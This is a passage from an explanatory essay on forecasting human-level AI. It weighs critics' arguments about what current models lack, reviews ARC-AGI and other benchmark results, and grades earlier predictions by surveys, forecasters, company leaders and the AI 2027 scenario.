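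The November forecast leaves little time for such delays. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the group's range. Her forecast implies about a 70% chance (0.5 / 0.7) that TED-AI will follow by the end of 2027 if SAR arrives that year, even though SAR might not arrive until the autumn. Someone who accepts METR's estimate and expects SAR in 2027, but thinks AI will need ten years of new data from medicine, business and other fields, would put TED-AI in the late 2030s.

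## Arguments that present methods lack something essential

People who expect a long delay between automated AI research and human-level AI usually think today's models lack some ability that more training of the same kind won't supply, but they disagree about which one. The table lists the best-known answers, each with a result that would count against it.

| Critic | What present models lack | What would count against the argument |
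|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world to plan with | A language model that can run a household robot |
| Gary Marcus | Reliable reasoning with explicit symbols and rules | Few errors on open-ended tasks unlike those in training |
| François Chollet | The ability to learn new skills efficiently | Learning as fast as people do on tasks that developers had not prepared for |
| Dwarkesh Patel, in 2025 | Learning on the job | A model that gets better over months of work, as a new employee does |
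| Ege Erdil | Much of what jobs require and tests leave out | Automation of whole jobs soon after high test scores |

### Text and the physical world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI from large language models (LLMs). "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said that year, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks a system needs to predict how each action it might take would change the world, so that it can choose the best action. A person carrying a full cup through a door makes such predictions without putting them into words.

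He also compares the amounts of data that language models and children receive. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* gives his figure of 30 trillion tokens, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, for training a competitive language model. That is nearly all the freely available text on the internet. If a child's eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she receives as much in 14,000 hours, before her fourth birthday. But most of what she sees is almost identical to what she saw a moment earlier, so she probably learns much less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. People born blind receive hardly any of this visual data and still become as intelligent as anyone else.

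Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes nearly the opposite view of text. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he argues that a model must learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, and that language therefore leads to ever broader abilities.

LeCun made his most testable claim at a conference in 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data, and said this is why nobody has domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. That November, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. A model that was completely useless with such signals could not have done this, though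 a simulation is much more orderly than a real home.

Models built for robots do better on narrower work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one part a minute, it would still make a mistake about every 25 minutes. LeCun could also accept this result without changing his mind, because the developers designed the model for robots.

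His claim about sensor data was too strong, but he is still right that language models do not run household robots. His statement about "just" scaling is hard to test because, as with the question in the AAAI survey, it is unclear which methods count. He had not softened that statement by April 2026, when he called the industry's bet on language models reaching human level "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026).

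### Symbols and reliable reasoning

Marcus has long argued that neural networks learn statistical patterns and fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data. He wants to combine these networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules, as ordinary computer programs do.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that the model looked like a genuine advance. Testers had found that in unfamiliar games it wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of its position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product builds such symbolic models of a world, which he had campaigned for over nearly a decade.

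The result supports Marcus's view that symbols help. It may also count against the idea that engineers have to add a separate symbolic system, since the model could have learnt to write rules through ordinary training. Marcus points out that outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they don't know how the model works.

Marcus had more doubts about reliability. He called the robustness of the new ability the key question, and suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where a computer can check the answers. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work two months later fit this expectation. But Marcus gave no error rate, so almost any imperfect model would have fit it.

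Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more precise. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, and in September 2026 Marcus wrote that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. He has an interest in the outcome, and he wrote before AI's best mathematical results of that autumn, but the tasks are at least specific enough that someone could prove him wrong.

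### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently. A program that has played millions of games of chess may be unbeatable yet unable to learn draughts. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability by giving people and machines problems that neither has seen before.

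In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, every closed shape might take the colour of the single dot inside it. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers should not help much.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how the game works, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some games hidden so nobody can memorise them. The score depends on how few moves a player needs, so a score of 70% does not mean a model finished 70% of the games.

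| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | | |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

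The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by Chollet and colleagues, and the others come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Chollet was right that making models bigger would not be enough. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that GPT-4.5, then among the largest models, was far behind people on these puzzles, while methods that let a system adapt to each new problem had brought rapid progress since 2024. But reasoning models were solving such puzzles within 14 months of o3's 3% score, so that score did not show a permanent limit.

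The two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard set-up carries forward only the notes it selects. In the adapted set-up, software keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

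The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the surrounding software (the harness) too much credit for the 99.9% score. Neither change to the set-up gives the model any information about the games, and keeping its earlier reasoning helps only if that reasoning was good. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would do worse too. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, and on it Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted scores are a better guide to what a model can do when its developer equips it well.

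### What a pass proves

The best argument that these models have closed Chollet's gap is that they passed the kind of test he proposed. GPT-6 Astra played games it had not seen, without instructions, and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. If low scores showed that models could not learn new skills, high scores on the same test should count as evidence that they now can, because rejecting every test once a model passes it would make the claim impossible to disprove.

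Much smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that was built on an open model, ran without internet access and scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. It did not train on the test games, and learnt about each one only by keeping notes and small programs in its own files.

The main argument that present methods lack something essential is that models that score well on one version of a test have scored poorly on the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. A system with a general ability to learn new skills should not do so much worse when the puzzles become games, even if poor memory explains part of the drop. High scores on the older test also do not require broad knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with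 only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, more than ten times o3's score.

Once a test is famous, developers can prepare for its type of problem without seeing the hidden examples. A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that a model has closed the gap, and that any model that has closed it is certain to pass.

| Chance of passing without closing the gap | Chance that a model that passes has closed it |
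|---|---|
| 10%, if nobody prepared for the test | 81% |
| 70%, if developers prepared thoroughly | 38% |

The second row is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A pass after thorough preparation is still some evidence that the gap has closed, but much weaker evidence than a surprise success. The leading companies have not disclosed how much they trained their models on similar games, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to the truth.

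It would be unfair to accuse Chollet of changing his standard only after models passed it. In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed some "fluid intelligence" but revealed little about how close a system was to human level. More recently, according to Summify, he attributed the success of coding agents to automatic checks such as software tests, and not necessarily to greater fluid intelligence. He also predicted AGI by 2030, at about the time of the sixth or seventh ARC-AGI test. A critic of present methods can therefore expect human-level AI soon if he thinks someone will find better ones.

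His idea of efficiency leaves open whether training counts. GPT-6 Astra learnt the new games in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. It therefore falls far short of the standard set by Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read much less than people have and learnt much better from it.

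ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Critics of AI's mathematical results make a similar distinction. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. ARC-AGI-4 could therefore expose a real gap that matters less than critics expect.

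### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel thought that models' inability to learn continuously was the main limit on their value in office work. He forecast in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do. A new employee may be of little use in her first month, but after a year she knows her customers, her manager's preferences and the mistakes to avoid. 80,000 Hours notes that models in a new job plateau quickly, and that this problem saw little visible progress in 2025.

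In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies' own spending showed that a model that learns like a person was still far away. The companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learnt to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this would be pointless if a model that learnt like a person were close. The spending might still make sense for a company with competitors, which could want better Excel skills this year even if it expected a general learner in two years.

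He also pointed to revenue. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies were earning far less, according to Raydata's *What are we scaling?* (2025). Patel did not think slow adoption could explain the gap, because an AI worker could read a company's files in minutes and employers could avoid the risk of a bad hire. For 2030, he predicted revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year and substantial progress on continual learning, but not the automation of all office work.

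In November 2026, Patel brought his forecast for superintelligence forward to 2030 at the latest, but he did not say that models could now learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that people still master new video games much faster. (The claim about video games is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, unless he means commercial games, which are far more complicated.) He now thinks that automated AI researchers will fill the gap by making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

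He supports this with a study he helped fund. It compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better text explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better model designs did. The text had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more of it, without being experts in the subjects it covered. If that also holds for other kinds of training, an AI that is good only at AI research could improve models in many fields. It may not hold for the video editor, because most of what the editor needs to know is in his employer's head.

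Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects less from automated research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at some of the engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He and Patel disagree mostly about whether the missing ability will come from a large number of experiments or from an idea nobody has had yet.

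Written notes may be a partial substitute. The agents in Frieder's system saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that they read later. This worked for games that fit into a nine-hour run. But an employee builds up knowledge over years and leaves much of it unwritten, so success with notes in a game is only weak evidence that they would work in an office.

Patel's 2025 description of the problem has therefore held up better than the forecast he based on it. He no longer believes the forecast, though it could still prove correct because 2030 and 2032 are years away.

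### Test scores and the economy

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that high test scores do not show that AI is close to automating the economy, because most tests, including METR's, leave out the messier parts of a job. His median forecast for full automation is still 2040, mainly because he doubts that AI could keep improving itself quickly without more chips and real-world data.

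According to Patel, he also made two predictions for the end of 2027 that anyone will be able to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and AI that can control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If AI can do neither by then, progress will have been slower than even he expected. His broader argument is harder to test because he does not specify how far the economy should lag behind the scores.

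*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures part of that distance. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

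A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months counts against the view that AI was becoming more impressive without becoming much more useful. Patel argued a version of this view in 2025. The rise does not settle Erdil's argument, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends when the client has the files. The index does not cover physical work or the parts of a permanent job that depend on learning over time.

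It also does not measure how much money AI saves. If a person's work on a project costs $1,000, an AI's attempt costs $20, and a person has to redo the 58.7% that the AI gets wrong, the average cost per project is $607.

| Cost of checking the AI's work | Average total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 + $100 + $587 = $707 | 29% |
| $400 | $20 + $400 + $587 = $1,007 | None |

A client who can judge a logo at a glance should already try the AI first. A client who needs an expert to check an engineering drawing line by line would save nothing by doing so, even though the AI succeeds equally often at both tasks.

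## How earlier forecasts compared with what happened

Researchers have predicted human-level AI almost since the field began, and every predicted date that has passed has been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

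These failures show that leading researchers can be confident and wrong about their own field. They don't show that today's dates are also too early, because a forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. A 1970 forecast of 2060 may still turn out to be as wrong as Simon's. Simon and Minsky also had no measured trend to extend. Forecasts of smaller advances are better evidence, since we can learn within a few years whether they were too early or too late.

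### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collects predictions from 421 people, made between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Epoch AI compared the 421 respondents' median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
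|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
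| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median answer was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, and these errors largely cancelled in the combined figure.

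When forecasting scores on Cybench, a hacking test, some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it that year.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error.

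Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were therefore reasonably well calibrated on the benchmarks but much too confident about revenue.

### The surprise in mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

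| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million.

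Three years later, forecasters were still underestimating AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but reports that AI reached 94% that September.

Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that Epoch fixed or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because they contained errors. A model may get no credit for solving a problem if the answer key is wrong. But the forecasts were too low even on the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for a model released before the repairs.

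Forecasts about unsolved problems were much less accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October, OpenAI had reported solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

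A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. On the simplest of the curves that AI Impacts fits to its answers, a 50% chance within about 30 years implies a 4% chance within the first 21 months. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2027, and Todd gave 7%. Any one of these forecasters could have been unlucky, but so many low probabilities suggest a shared mistake. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted what happened. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

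In 2023 researchers expected machines to do every task slightly before they solved a mathematical problem of this kind. AI now seems to have solved one while still failing at a good deal of ordinary office work, so the researchers probably misjudged which was harder as well as how long the mathematics would take. Their error on the mathematics is therefore not a reason to conclude that human-level AI will also arrive 28 years early.

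### The old trend and the new one

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show that a whole panel can guess too low. When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that any model could do with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

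The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days. The table compares this with the trends METR had already measured.

| Days per doubling | Source of the rate | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 216 | Implied by the experts' forecast | 3.4 hours |
| 196 | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| 131 | Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| 89 | Trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

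The median expert therefore expected slightly less than the long-run trend implied, although the horizon had been growing much faster for at least two years. Todd had forecast six hours, close to what the trend since 2023 implied, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

Todd attributes his own low forecasts to the same choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends. Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she forecast the 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

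| Method | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
| Trend since 2024, as first measured | 43 hours |
| Growth in 2025 alone | 54 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| Cotra's middle 60% | 15 to 40 hours |

On 20 February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 hours on 3 March. By then Cotra thought 24 hours was far too low a forecast for the end of the year, and she expected more than 100 hours. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of the year, so her new forecast may be slightly too high.

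When either of two trends could continue, choosing a number between them is a sensible way to limit the error, but the range around that number should include both. The top of Cotra's middle 60% range was 40 hours, below what the trend since 2024 would have given, even though she says she took that trend seriously. She thinks she would have done better to extend the previous year's growth and ignore the six years before it. That rule would have worked well in 2026, but it would fail badly in the first year of a slowdown.

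### Percentage points and ratios

Todd also blames how he read benchmark scores. On a steadily improving test, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Suppose, for example, that the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) quadruple every six months.

| Months | Actual score | Forecast that adds 5.5 points each time | Forecast that multiplies by 3.75 each time |
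|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 12 | 25% | 13% | 28% |
| 18 | 57% | 18.5% | Over 100% |
| 24 | 84% | 24% | |
| 30 | 95% | 29.5% | |

Both forecasters start from the same two results. The one who adds points falls further behind over time, while the one who multiplies does well for six months and then predicts an impossible score. Extending the odds avoids both problems, although real benchmarks don't exactly follow the curve this produces. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to approach 90% because they knew that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the range, but the scores stopped at about 81%, and Epoch AI is not sure why.

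AI systems at first scored low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, as they did on the tests in the first rows of the table. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts and superforecasters, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

These misses amount to fewer independent errors than they seem to. Reasoning models are good at mathematics, programming and METR's tasks for much the same reason, so a forecaster who underestimated these models would be too low on all three. If the faster trend had ended in 2025, the same forecasters would probably have been roughly right on all three.

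### Company leaders

Predictions by company leaders and other famous people have more often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. It counts the AI gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad as a hit and the other four as misses:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
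- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones.

Two of these verdicts depend on the site's interpretation of the forecast. It marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. The increase refutes his advice about training, but an AI could read scans better than a radiologist without reducing the number of radiologists. Altman's forecast looks more accurate if coding agents count as part of the workforce. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

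One hit in five is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its hit rate may be higher because its forecasters are better or because they choose easier questions.

Todd's rule for the leaders' recent forecasts is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as predicted, Amodei's January 2025 prediction of AI better than almost all humans at almost everything in about two years would come true between 2027 and 2031. Nobody has tested the rule over such a long period. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance that Anthropic's similar prediction for early 2027 comes true at about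 6%.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project included dated details in its *AI 2027* scenario partly so that it could check them later. It expresses the result as a pace, where 50% means that progress that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

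The figure depends on how the group averages. Averaging the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, but seven of these are about compute, so the group preferred to average by category. The AI Futures Project also found that time horizons had grown at 104% of the pace in its original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of those was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* has the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

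The scenario did worse on politics and security. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the leading American company is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Neither was true by August. The group calls its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error, though it suspects that it chose a poor measure. The leading American company was also at most two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

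The group is grading its own work. A pace of 75% overstates its error, because its members' median dates were later than the scenario's. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if the pace stays at 75%, and in early 2028 if it is 60%. Both dates depend on later steps falling behind by the same proportion as the steps so far, which were mostly improvements in coding and growth in spending.

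### Output and jobs

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now. Todd was one of them, though he underestimated most of the technical progress.

Revenue grew much faster than expected without changing this. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. That is roughly a thousandth of the world economy, so the companies could earn twice what forecasters expected without a noticeable difference in world output.

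A correct forecast of little change is weaker evidence of skill than a correct forecast of a surprise. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of predicting no change or a rule of extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, where both rules work well. Both rules have also worked so far for output and jobs, but they would miss the start of any large effect.

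### From short forecasts to long ones

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Those who expected it later scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. If the forecasters who did well over a year or two had agreed about when HLMI would arrive, their dates would deserve extra weight, but these results show no such agreement.

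People can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how much high scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If two people predict the same score for next year, we can't use the actual score to tell whose forecast date for human-level AI is better.

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. Experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This greatly exaggerates the evidence, because better language models improved all four results at once. The results are still a reason to trust the experts more on near-term AI, even though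 the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy is a much weaker reason to trust them about later decades. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. The long-term questions were about catastrophes, not dates for AGI, and only a few of the settled ones concerned AI. Short-run and long-run accuracy on AI itself could therefore still be linked, though nobody has yet demonstrated this.

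The choice of questions also affects these comparisons, because forecasters can score only what they can specify and measure, and AI companies can train their models on the same kinds of task. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows the effect on Cotra's forecasts for that year. In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by December and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance, then checked the forecasts in August.

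| Field | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Mathematics good enough, writing doubtful |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
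| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Far from done |

Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was furthest ahead in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and only about on schedule in organising events, which depends on suppliers, guests and changing plans. She adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Human-level AI has to do both kinds of work, and extending the mathematics results to all work would give an earlier date for it than extending the results for organising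 events.

The tournament's question about whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists will be settled in 2030. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he says so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the difference between the experts' 91% and the superforecasters' 99% will be too small to show which group understood AI better.
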